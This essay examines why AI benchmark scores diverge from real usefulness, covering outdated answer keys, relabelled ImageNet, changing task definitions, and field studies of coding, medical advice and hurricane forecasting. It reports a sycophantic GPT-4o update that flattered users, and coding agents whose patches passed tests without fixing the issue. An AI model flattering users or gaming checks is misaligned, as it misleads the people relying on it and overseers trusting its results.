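OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic update. The model's results were generally good on OpenAI's benchmarks, which covered mathematics, coding and chat, among other things. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific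 test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

User ratings also helped create the fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it believes this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

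OpenAI withdrew the update partly because of user feedback, but it doesn't report how many people objected. Perhaps most users would have kept pressing thumbs-up. OpenAI was also worried about people who relied on the model for personal advice, and someone who enjoys being agreed with may not notice the harm. The company has since said it will block a release over problems like this even when A/B tests look good.

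What people hear about a model beforehand also affects how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models for three short tasks, after reading a description that made the model sound better than it was, worse than it was, or neither. The quality of people's work depended on the model they used, not on the description. Changes in their opinion of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, and had no detectable link to the quality of their work.

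Morabito and colleagues extend this conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. That goes beyond their experiment, because Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. But Miller and Tang point out other weaknesses in Arena: nobody knows who the voters are, style may sway them, and some developers privately tested several versions of a model and disclosed only favourable results.

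People also approve of work because they have missed its mistakes. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later designed a display that listed each task's requirements and marked which ones the agent had met. Twelve new participants judged finished answers correctly 73 percent of the time with the old display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. A developer who measured only confidence would have concluded that the new display was a clear improvement.

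## How the definition of a task changes while the test stays fixed

Voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please while the models they judged stayed the same. A score can also lose its meaning without anyone's standards rising. The facts behind a question may change, researchers may change what counts as a correct answer, or the name of a skill may come to refer to a different task. After any of these changes, an unchanged model's score can rise, fall or stay the same.

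### When the correct answer changes

SelfAware, a set of questions released in 2023, includes a question about which country has the most people. The stored answer is China, but the correct answer is now India. A model that answers "China" still gets the point. If the maintainers correct the answer key, that model will lose the point and a model that answers "India" will gain one, although neither model has changed.

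*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often stored answers were out of date in five factual benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. The researchers picked out the time-sensitive questions, searched the web for current answers, and compared these with the stored ones. By July 2025, the stored answer was out of date for 24 percent of these questions in Natural Questions and 64 percent in BoolQ, with the other three benchmarks in between. Both of those benchmarks date from 2019, so age was a poor predictor of how outdated a benchmark was. The share of outdated answers across a whole benchmark is smaller, because many questions have permanent answers. Some of the mismatches are probably search errors, since human checkers judged only about 90 percent of a sample of retrieved answers accurate.

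An outdated key does most harm to models that know the new answer. Let y be the stored answer, y* the current one and ŷ the model's. Jiang and colleagues calculate, over the time-sensitive questions,

drift = share with y ≠ y*

misleading rate = share with ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y

alignment gap = (share with ŷ = y*) − (share with ŷ = y)

Suppose 30 of 100 stored answers are out of date. An older model gives the stored answer every time, so it scores 100 by the key and 70 by current facts. A newer model gets the 70 unchanged questions right and gives the current answer to 20 of the other 30. It scores 70 by the key and 90 by current facts, so scoring by the key ranks the models in the wrong order. The newer model's misleading rate, the share of all questions where the key marks a current answer wrong, is 20 percent. Among the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the rate ranged from 8 to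 24 percent, and GPT-4o mini had the highest on four of the five benchmarks.

Whether an outdated answer counts as wrong can also depend on what the test is for. BoolQ includes a passage with each question, and many of the passages are old. When Jiang and colleagues supplied them, one model's alignment gap fell from about +3 points to −12, because it followed the passage instead of giving the current fact. Following the passage is a fault in a test of current knowledge but correct in a test of reading comprehension.

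*Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EverydayBench, a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. The benchmark fixes the conditions a good result must meet instead of storing an answer, so many different bags could qualify. A program checks things like arithmetic, and a judge model checks the agent's claims against the cited web pages as they stand on the day of judging.

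To find out how much the date matters, the researchers judged the same set of outputs for all 77 tasks three times. The average score fell from 68.98 percent at first to 63.01 percent after 20 days and 61.42 percent after 30. In that time, details such as prices and availability had changed on the cited pages. Inconsistent judging is unlikely to explain the drop, because scores from five judgings of another fixed set of outputs differed by less than one point.

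The first and last scores are both useful. The first, about 69 percent, measures the work on the day the agent delivered it, and the last, about 61 percent, measures how useful it was to someone who acted on it a month later. If the researchers had saved the web pages on the first day and judged the work against those copies, the score would have stayed near 69 percent.

Huang and colleagues also had three agents repeat the tasks 30 days after their first attempt, and judged each batch immediately. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents' ranking did not change. On individual tasks, 87.4 percent of pairwise comparisons between agents had the same result both times. Three agents is a small sample, but the result supports the practice in *RMSWeb* (2026), which tests all its models on live websites within the same period.

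Tasks on live websites can also become impossible. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark that stores the steps a person took to complete each task. They found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated steps. The same task drift affected 43 percent of the faulty tasks in Buchanan and colleagues' audit of Terminal-Bench.

Different teams then repair the same benchmark in different ways. WebVoyager, another test on live websites, began with 643 tasks. RMSWeb uses 588 of them, while *Back to Basics* (2026) uses 536 and moves some travel dates forward by three years. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that another team made tasks easier, for instance by accepting a 4.5-star cookie recipe instead of the five-star one originally required. An agent that solved 500 of the original tasks and failed all those that the other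 teams removed would score 78 percent on the full set, 85 percent on the 588 tasks and 93 percent on the 536. *Back to Basics* warns that its scores are not comparable with those on the full set, but a table that gives only the benchmark's name would not show the difference.

### When the rule for a correct answer changes

ImageNet's photographs are the same as in 2012, but researchers have changed what counts as a correct answer several times. The original rule allowed one label per photograph. ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a category and asked people whether each picture contained it. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard therefore got the label of whichever search had found it. A few categories were also near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

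In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers use to compare models, allowing several labels for each. The candidates were the original label and others that image models proposed. Where the models did not all agree with the original label, five people judged whether each candidate was in the picture. A model's first guess now counted as correct if it matched any accepted label. The team dropped the 3,163 images left with no label.

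| Entrant | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| NoisyStudent | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |

Every model scored higher on the new labels, but the apparent gains of the later models shrank. Each point of improvement on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new labels in the lower-scoring half of the models, which were mostly the earlier ones, and only 0.51 points in the higher-scoring half. NoisyStudent's lead over BiT-L fell from 0.83 points to 0.01.

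Some shrinkage was likely anyway, because a more lenient rule leaves strong models fewer mistakes to correct. The pictures labelled "desktop computer" give more direct evidence that models had learned which of several correct names ImageNet's makers were likely to have used. Most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would have picked "desktop computer" about 30 percent of the time, but NoisyStudent picked it 71 percent of the time. Predicting the makers' choice earns points only under the old rule.

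Recht and colleagues found that gains on ImageNet carried over in full to new photographs, but they had followed the original labelling procedure. A model that had learned the patterns in that labelling would have benefited on both tests. Their experiment was therefore good evidence that models were not tuned to particular images, but much weaker evidence that they were not tuned to the labelling rule.

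In their last comparison, Beyer and colleagues score the original labels against the new ones, as they would a model's answers. The original labels get 90.02 percent, slightly below the two best models. The new labels could favour the models that proposed them, because raters saw only the original label and labels that a model had suggested. BiT-L was one of those models, but NoisyStudent was not, and it also beat the original labels.

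The rule has since changed again. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, judge about 12 percent of the original labels wrong and find that a third of the images need more than one label. They had planned to label every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they now label only what a viewer notices immediately. Other questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, also came up only once the work had begun.

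Under these labels, GPT-5.4 gains 5.1 points, from 72.5 to 77.6 percent, while EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's own labels, gains only 0.05 points and stays at about 91.4 percent. The gap between the two models shrinks by about five points, though neither model has changed. EVA-02's score barely moves because its gains and losses nearly cancel out. By Volkov and colleagues' figures, it was right on about 1,400 images whose original label they rejected, so it must have lost credit on nearly as many others.

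### When the job changes

The same word on a results table can also come to describe a different kind of work.

| Name | Short version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write one function (HumanEval) | Change an existing project so that hidden tests pass (SWE-bench) |
| Retrieval | Find one fact planted in a long text (needle-in-a-haystack) | Search live websites and combine the findings (Mind2Web 2) |
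| Research | Answer one graduate-level science question (GPQA) | Find, select and cite a week's work on a topic for a digest (EverydayBench) |

The short versions need only a model and a question, while the longer ones give the model tools and require many steps. Zhu and colleagues report that tests of single functions have largely become part of ordinary training and evaluation, and that developers' recent reports feature browsing and agent tasks instead.

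An unchanged model keeps its HumanEval score however much programmers' requests change. If testers switch to the longer version of the task, its "coding" score may fall. A model that writes a correct function 95 percent of the time would complete only about 60 percent of project changes that each need ten correct functions, assuming its mistakes are independent. The score could instead rise, because an agent with tools can run its code and correct mistakes. The time allowed also matters, as it did on Terminal-Bench. On EverydayBench, GPT-6 Sol in the same harness passed 30 percent of tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 45 percent at its highest.

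San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose criteria for deciding when to retire a test. Some are familiar from earlier sections, such as saturation, contamination and labelling errors. Others concern changes outside the test:

- Task obsolescence means that the task no longer matters or that models have effectively solved it. The example is a large suite, BIG-bench, that gives unscrambling letters into words the same weight as reasoning about causes.
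- An invalidated assumption is a simplification that no longer fits the use. The needle-in-a-haystack test assumes that retrieval means finding one fact, but real applications usually have to find several and reason about them together.
- Semantic drift means that the meaning of a task or label has changed, as the meanings of words do.

San Joaquin and colleagues recommend partial retirement when maintainers can correct a fault, for example by removing leaked items. They typically recommend full retirement when the task is obsolete or the benchmark's assumptions have been invalidated, because correcting the answer key would still leave the benchmark testing the wrong task. They would also let government agencies and other outsiders decide to retire a benchmark, since some benchmarks no longer have active developers and AI companies have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models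 look good. The criteria have no numerical thresholds, and they compare them to case law, so there is plenty of room to dispute how the criteria apply.

Retiring the needle test entirely seems excessive. A low score is still a useful warning, because a model that can't find one fact will not reliably combine five. But a high score has lost most of its value. If a model finds each fact 95 percent of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all five only 77 percent of the time, and it must still reason about them. Developers could keep the test as a minimum requirement and stop presenting it as a measure of retrieval.

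Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) applies a similar argument to a whole style of test. These tests usually consisted of text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts could complete in several hours but AI could not. Epoch AI calls this design obsolete because models have saturated many of the tests that use it, including GPQA. It advises test designers to give up at least one of those features.

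Test designers could add images, for instance. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40 percent. Designers could also set longer tasks, such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones people use, or playing a series of card games in which a player has to learn from one game to the next.

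Dropping the requirement that answers be easy to grade is harder, but people in many fields already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. An AI system could similarly enter a short-story contest or submit an article to a law review. The remaining option is to drop the requirement that experts do better than AI, and set problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check.

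Much of this argument is about saturation, which doesn't by itself show that the job has changed. GPQA would have stopped separating the best models even if everyone still wanted short answers to science questions. Epoch AI also still sees a use for reasoning tests. When an agent fails a long practical task, a short test can help show whether poor reasoning was the cause.

### The case for keeping a test frozen

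If testers replace a benchmark whenever the job changes, they can't say how much better this year's models are than those of five years ago. *Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) describes the same problem in American schools, where what pupils learn keeps changing but the test must stay constant to measure progress. The United States therefore runs two national assessments, a long-term one that tracks progress and a main one that keeps up with current teaching (The Nation's Report Card, *What Does the NAEP Long-Term Trend Reading Assessment Measure?*).

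Even small revisions to a test can make its scores harder to compare over time. American reading scores appeared to fall steeply between 1984 and 1986, partly because of seemingly minor changes to the assessment (Zwick, 1992). *TimeWarp* (2026) raises a similar objection to testing agents on live websites, where researchers can't control the updates or fully reproduce old results.

This is a good reason to keep old tests running, but testers can also compare models over years without freezing the test. Ho recommends bridge studies, in which testers give the old and new versions side by side. In the most thorough kind, they do so on two occasions, which shows whether the difference between the versions is changing. If the versions don't match, each still measures progress between the two dates separately. Bridge studies should be easier in AI than in schools, because the pupils of 2015 have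 grown older, while a model from 2023 can take a 2026 test unchanged if someone still has a working copy of the model.

The first and last benchmarks in a linked chain can still measure different things. Ho compares such a chain to a consumer price index, which replaced rotary phones with mobile phones as people stopped buying the old kind. The index only has to be meaningful over a moving window of a few years, so nobody needs to know what a rotary phone would cost now. An AI index built this way could show progress on whatever "coding" meant in each period, but not how much better a 2026 model is than a 2021 model at one fixed job.

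*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links tests on a larger scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a single capability number, but that number doesn't predict every score well. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

### Dating the test and its target

Testers can keep a frozen benchmark and still avoid misleading people if they publish two dates: the date of the test (its items, answer key and grading rule) and the date of the target (the facts or work the score is supposed to represent). For example, "72 percent on Natural Questions" could become "72 percent against the 2019 answers, as a test of facts known in 2019". Readers can compare that score with others graded against the same answers, but they would need a current answer key to estimate how often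 the model is right about the world in 2026.

A question can also contain its own date. "Which country had the most people in January 2020?" has a permanent answer, but it can't show whether a model is up to date. For live tasks, testers need to record when the agent worked and when the judge checked the result, since 30 days changed scores by more than seven points on EverydayBench.

Some developers have begun to keep such records. *WebFovea* (2026) found that in 13 of 100 web tasks the stored answer no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition, such as the warming effect of a gas over 100 years instead of 20. It suggests storing each answer with a timestamped screenshot of the evidence. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises regular manual checks of its benchmark's web-based answers, a new version number for every change, and an archive of old versions so that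 earlier results can still be interpreted.

It is harder to establish when a task such as "coding" changed than when a fact changed. Anyone can look up roughly when India's population overtook China's, but finding out when programmers began handing whole projects to AI would take repeated measurements of what they ask it to do. JetBrains' study of 4,782 coding sessions provides only one such measurement.

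## Whether higher scores show up in real work

Outdated answers and changing tasks are reasons to expect a score to be an inaccurate measure of a model's usefulness. To find out how inaccurate, researchers have to compare test results with results in use. They have done this for coding, medical advice and hurricane forecasting, and the gaps range from very large to very small.

### Maintainers against the automated grader

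A model that scores 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified may not be able to resolve 60 percent of the issues in a real project. In March 2026, METR checked this with project maintainers, who decide what code to accept. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The automated grader had passed 265 of the pull requests. The main analysis left out the other 31 and assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. This assumption slightly understates the models' performance, since some of the tests reject correct solutions.

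The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub without knowing who had written it, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they agreed to overlook missing tests, which a human contributor would normally have to supply.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50 percent, because its patches were accepted half as often as the human-written ones.

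After this adjustment, the automated grader's scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its code on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment.

The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, and the standard error of 2.7 doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap is almost certainly real, but it could range from about 16 points, if the baseline is 55 percent, to about 30, if it is 81 percent.

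The gap doesn't seem to come from maintainers being fussy about final details. They also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and about 85 percent of the human patches were rated 80 percent or higher. Even when METR counted every patch that met this low bar as a success, the models' scores were about half what the automated grader gave them.

### Why maintainers said no

Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some passed the tests without fixing the issue. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much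 weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

These differences may have changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. METR used both sets of verdicts to estimate each model's 50 percent time horizon.

| Model | Horizon by automated grader | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
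| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second under the automated grader but ties for last when maintainers judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first under both, though its time horizon is about six times shorter under the maintainers. SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so many of these estimates fall outside the range of the data. METR considers only the overall difference between the grader's and maintainers' results reliable, so the change in ranking is only weak evidence against Hardt's view that rankings hold.

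Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have dealt with many of the complaints about style. The study therefore does not show that the agents were incapable of passing review, and METR does not present it as a fair comparison between AI and people. METR claims that people who read a benchmark score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve will overestimate how useful the agent is without further prompting or human feedback. It does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

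### A gap in level and a gap in rate

A model can do worse in use than on a test and still improve equally fast on both. Let T(t) be the best test score at time t and W(t) the success rate in real work. The gap in level is

G(t) = T(t) − W(t)

and the gap in the rate of improvement is the speed at which G grows:

G′(t) = T′(t) − W′(t)

Suppose the test score rises from 60 to 80 percent in a year. If the success rate on real work rises from 30 to 50 percent, the test overstates usefulness by 30 points throughout but measures the year's progress correctly. If the success rate rises only from 30 to 35 percent, the gap grows from 30 points to 45. The current level matters most to an employer choosing a tool today, while the rate of improvement matters most to someone forecasting what AI will do in three years.

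The maintainers' review is strong evidence that their acceptance rate is lower than the automated score, but weak evidence that it is rising more slowly. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The results also varied by project. Acceptance rose more than 20 points a year more slowly than the automated score in Sphinx and pytest, but 12 points a year faster in scikit-learn.

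Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, passing patches may not have become less useful. In the roughly 15 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of these tasks passing the tests rose from about a third to two thirds, or roughly 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58 percent of passing patches (the adjusted average), acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year. That is 12 points slower, so a constant proportion is enough to produce the whole difference. Someone who read the score as "twice as good as last year" might have been right even though the gap in points was widening.

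AI may improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks because real work is often harder to train for. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, developers can train a model directly to pass software tests, but a maintainer's opinion of its code is much harder to turn into a training reward.

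### Trials with working developers

The maintainers judged code that the agents had written without human help. A programmer at work can reject or fix a bad suggestion, but doing so takes time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial to measure how AI use affects the time developers spend on their work. Sixteen developers listed 246 real issues in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects had high standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers simulated a coin flip for each issue to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

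The researchers calculated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The clock covered changes made after review, not just the first draft. Fixing the tasks before the coin flip also mattered, because AI can increase the number of lines or pull requests without getting more work done. Some earlier field studies had relied on counts like these and found gains of 14 to 51 percent.

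The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent. The best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own, so someone relying on that benchmark would probably also have expected AI to save time.

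The trial's participants knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. Even at the time, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much safer lesson than "AI slows down developers".

Later evidence supports that caution. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took an estimated 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include a small slowdown.

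The true speedup was probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks where AI helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 20 percent of the total time, but if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the experiment will find no saving. Some developers refused to take part for the same reason, and a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any task had taken. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

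Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks but depend on people's impressions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that respondents estimated AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial. Value also differs from speed, since a person may use AI to build something that would never have been worth building by hand. Epoch AI similarly argues that estimates of how long AI-assisted code would have taken an unaided engineer are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI engineers would have built less or built it differently.

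### Work that OpenAI's staff hand to agents

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well coding agents do on the tasks that the company's researchers actually give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

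These figures can be roughly compared with METR's time horizons. An S-shaped curve like METR's, drawn through the two bands at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, only slightly slower than the 131 days METR estimated in January for models released since 2023. But the curve also became flatter, so the horizon for 80 percent success rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. How fast agents appear to be improving in use therefore depends on how reliable they have to be.

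In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that benchmarks implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict.

The contrast is large enough to matter, but the ratios are uncertain. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, not measured directly, and ratios at 80 percent are very sensitive to the slope of the curve. The tasks also differ, because test designers generally make sure a benchmark task has a solution, while a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible. As in Li's email example, people may also give a better agent harder work, which lowers its success rate.

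A high completion rate doesn't translate directly into faster research either. In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI said the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

### Medical advice with a person in the middle

The largest gap appeared when members of the public had to get the answer from the model themselves. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 participants chosen to resemble the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote the scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family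 doctor or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while the control group used other sources or their own judgement.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a trial of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. When researchers gave the models medical scenarios directly, the models identified 95 percent of the conditions and recommended the right action 56 percent of the time. People using the same models identified fewer than 35 percent of the conditions and chose the right action about 44 percent of the time. People without a chatbot, most of whom used a search engine, identified the condition more than 40 percent of the time.

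The conversations failed because participants often didn't know which details mattered, and because the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones that people couldn't tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to get immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal.

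A simple model shows why a better exam score would have helped so little. For a chatbot to lead someone to the right condition, the person has to give it enough information, it has to draw the right conclusion, and the person has to accept that conclusion:

P(person is right) = P(enough information) × P(model is right) × P(person accepts)

If the middle term, the model's accuracy, is 0.95 and the result is 0.35, the other two terms multiply to about 0.37, so each might be around 0.6. Raising the model's accuracy to 100 percent would raise people's accuracy only from 35 to 37 percent. The formula leaves out people who would know the answer without the model, but it fits the view of Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, that the models had enough knowledge and the problem was how people interacted with them.

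It also suggests what could close the gap. A model that asked how quickly the headache came on would raise the first term, and one that gave a single clear recommendation might raise the last. The three models in the trial date from 2024. Their successors may be better at both, but an exam that gives every relevant detail at the start can't show whether they are.

### Forecasts that the storm grades

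In hurricane forecasting, by contrast, the test and the use are nearly the same. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that predicts a storm's path, strength and wind field. The developers tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024, and its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its three-day position forecasts were off by around 100 km from 2023 to 2025, which includes both the test years and the model's first season in use.

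The results in live seasons have been just as good. Forecasters measure a model's skill against a simple baseline that knows only how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving. In general terms,

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

so a perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is worse than the baseline scores below 0. By this kind of measure, Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks DeepMind's model first for storm tracks in the 2025 Atlantic season and the official forecast of the US National Hurricane Center second.

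The model kept its lead the next year. Through September 6, it predicted tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It beat the official forecast by as much as 30 percent at five days. But the official forecast was not independent of the model, because the centre has used it to prepare its own forecasts since 2025 (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). On storm strength, the model only matched the official forecast, and a method that blends and corrects several models did better than both.

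The gap is small for several reasons. The model receives the same kind of atmospheric data in the test as in use, and nobody has to describe the storm to it in words. In both, it predicts where the storm goes and how strong it gets. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* explains that the National Hurricane Center scores the model's forecasts by comparing them with what each storm did. A distance in nautical miles means the same every season, whereas a project's coding standards may change. Developers also can't train on the answers, because the storms in a live season haven't happened yet.

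Similar methods don't guarantee similar results. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than the simple baseline. An average over both would have hidden the poor strength forecasts, which matter a great deal to people in a storm's way. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three on the previous year's storms. A live season will show whether it works as well on new ones.

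DeepMind's track scores don't measure how consistent its forecasts are from one run to the next, which forecasters value. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted path jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and more consistently. Local 10 explains that the centre deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid sudden swings, because officials have to decide on evacuations. A model can therefore have the lowest average error and still need a person to turn its output into a usable warning.

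### What goes with a large gap

| Study | Who or what judges the result in use | Does a person work with the model? | Can the model revise? | Gap between test and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' review | Project maintainers | No | No | 24 points after adjustment |
| Developer trials | Time until the developer finishes, including review | Yes | Yes | Slowdown in 2025 despite high scores; probable speedup since |
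| Medical trial | Researchers, from the person's final answer | Yes | Yes, in conversation | At least 60 points for conditions, about 12 for actions |
| Hurricane forecasts | The storm itself | No | Only by issuing a new forecast | Small for track and strength |

A chance to revise is not enough to close the gap. The medical trial has the largest difference in the table, even though the chatbots could have asked questions and corrected themselves. Revision helps when someone can recognise what is wrong. A maintainer can recognise a clumsy patch, but a worried patient often can't tell what is wrong with a chatbot's answer.

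Human involvement doesn't have a consistent effect either. Experienced developers could catch a model's errors before merging them, but checking took time. Members of the public failed to use most of the models' knowledge. The maintainers' review involved no collaboration and still found a large gap, because the maintainers applied broader standards than the test's grader. The hurricane forecasts differ from the other cases in that both the inputs and the standard of success stay the same. Four cases that differ in so many ways can't prove that this is the cause, but it fits the construct validity argument that a score supports conclusions only about what the test measures.

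### The objection that field studies are out of date

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that field studies are too slow and too small to correct them. A benchmark can test a new model on the day of its release, whereas the medical trial appeared in February 2026 with models from 2024. The maintainers' review covered three projects, and the newest model in it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first developer trial had only 16 participants, whose roughly 490 hours of work would have cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour.

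This is a good reason not to treat the old figures as facts about current models, for example by subtracting 24 points from a 2026 coding score or citing the 19 percent slowdown as the effect of AI on programmers today. But the age of the studies doesn't make the benchmarks more accurate. The 2024 chatbots already identified 95 percent of conditions when tested alone, so a newer model's score of 98 percent would be almost no evidence of whether people now get better advice.

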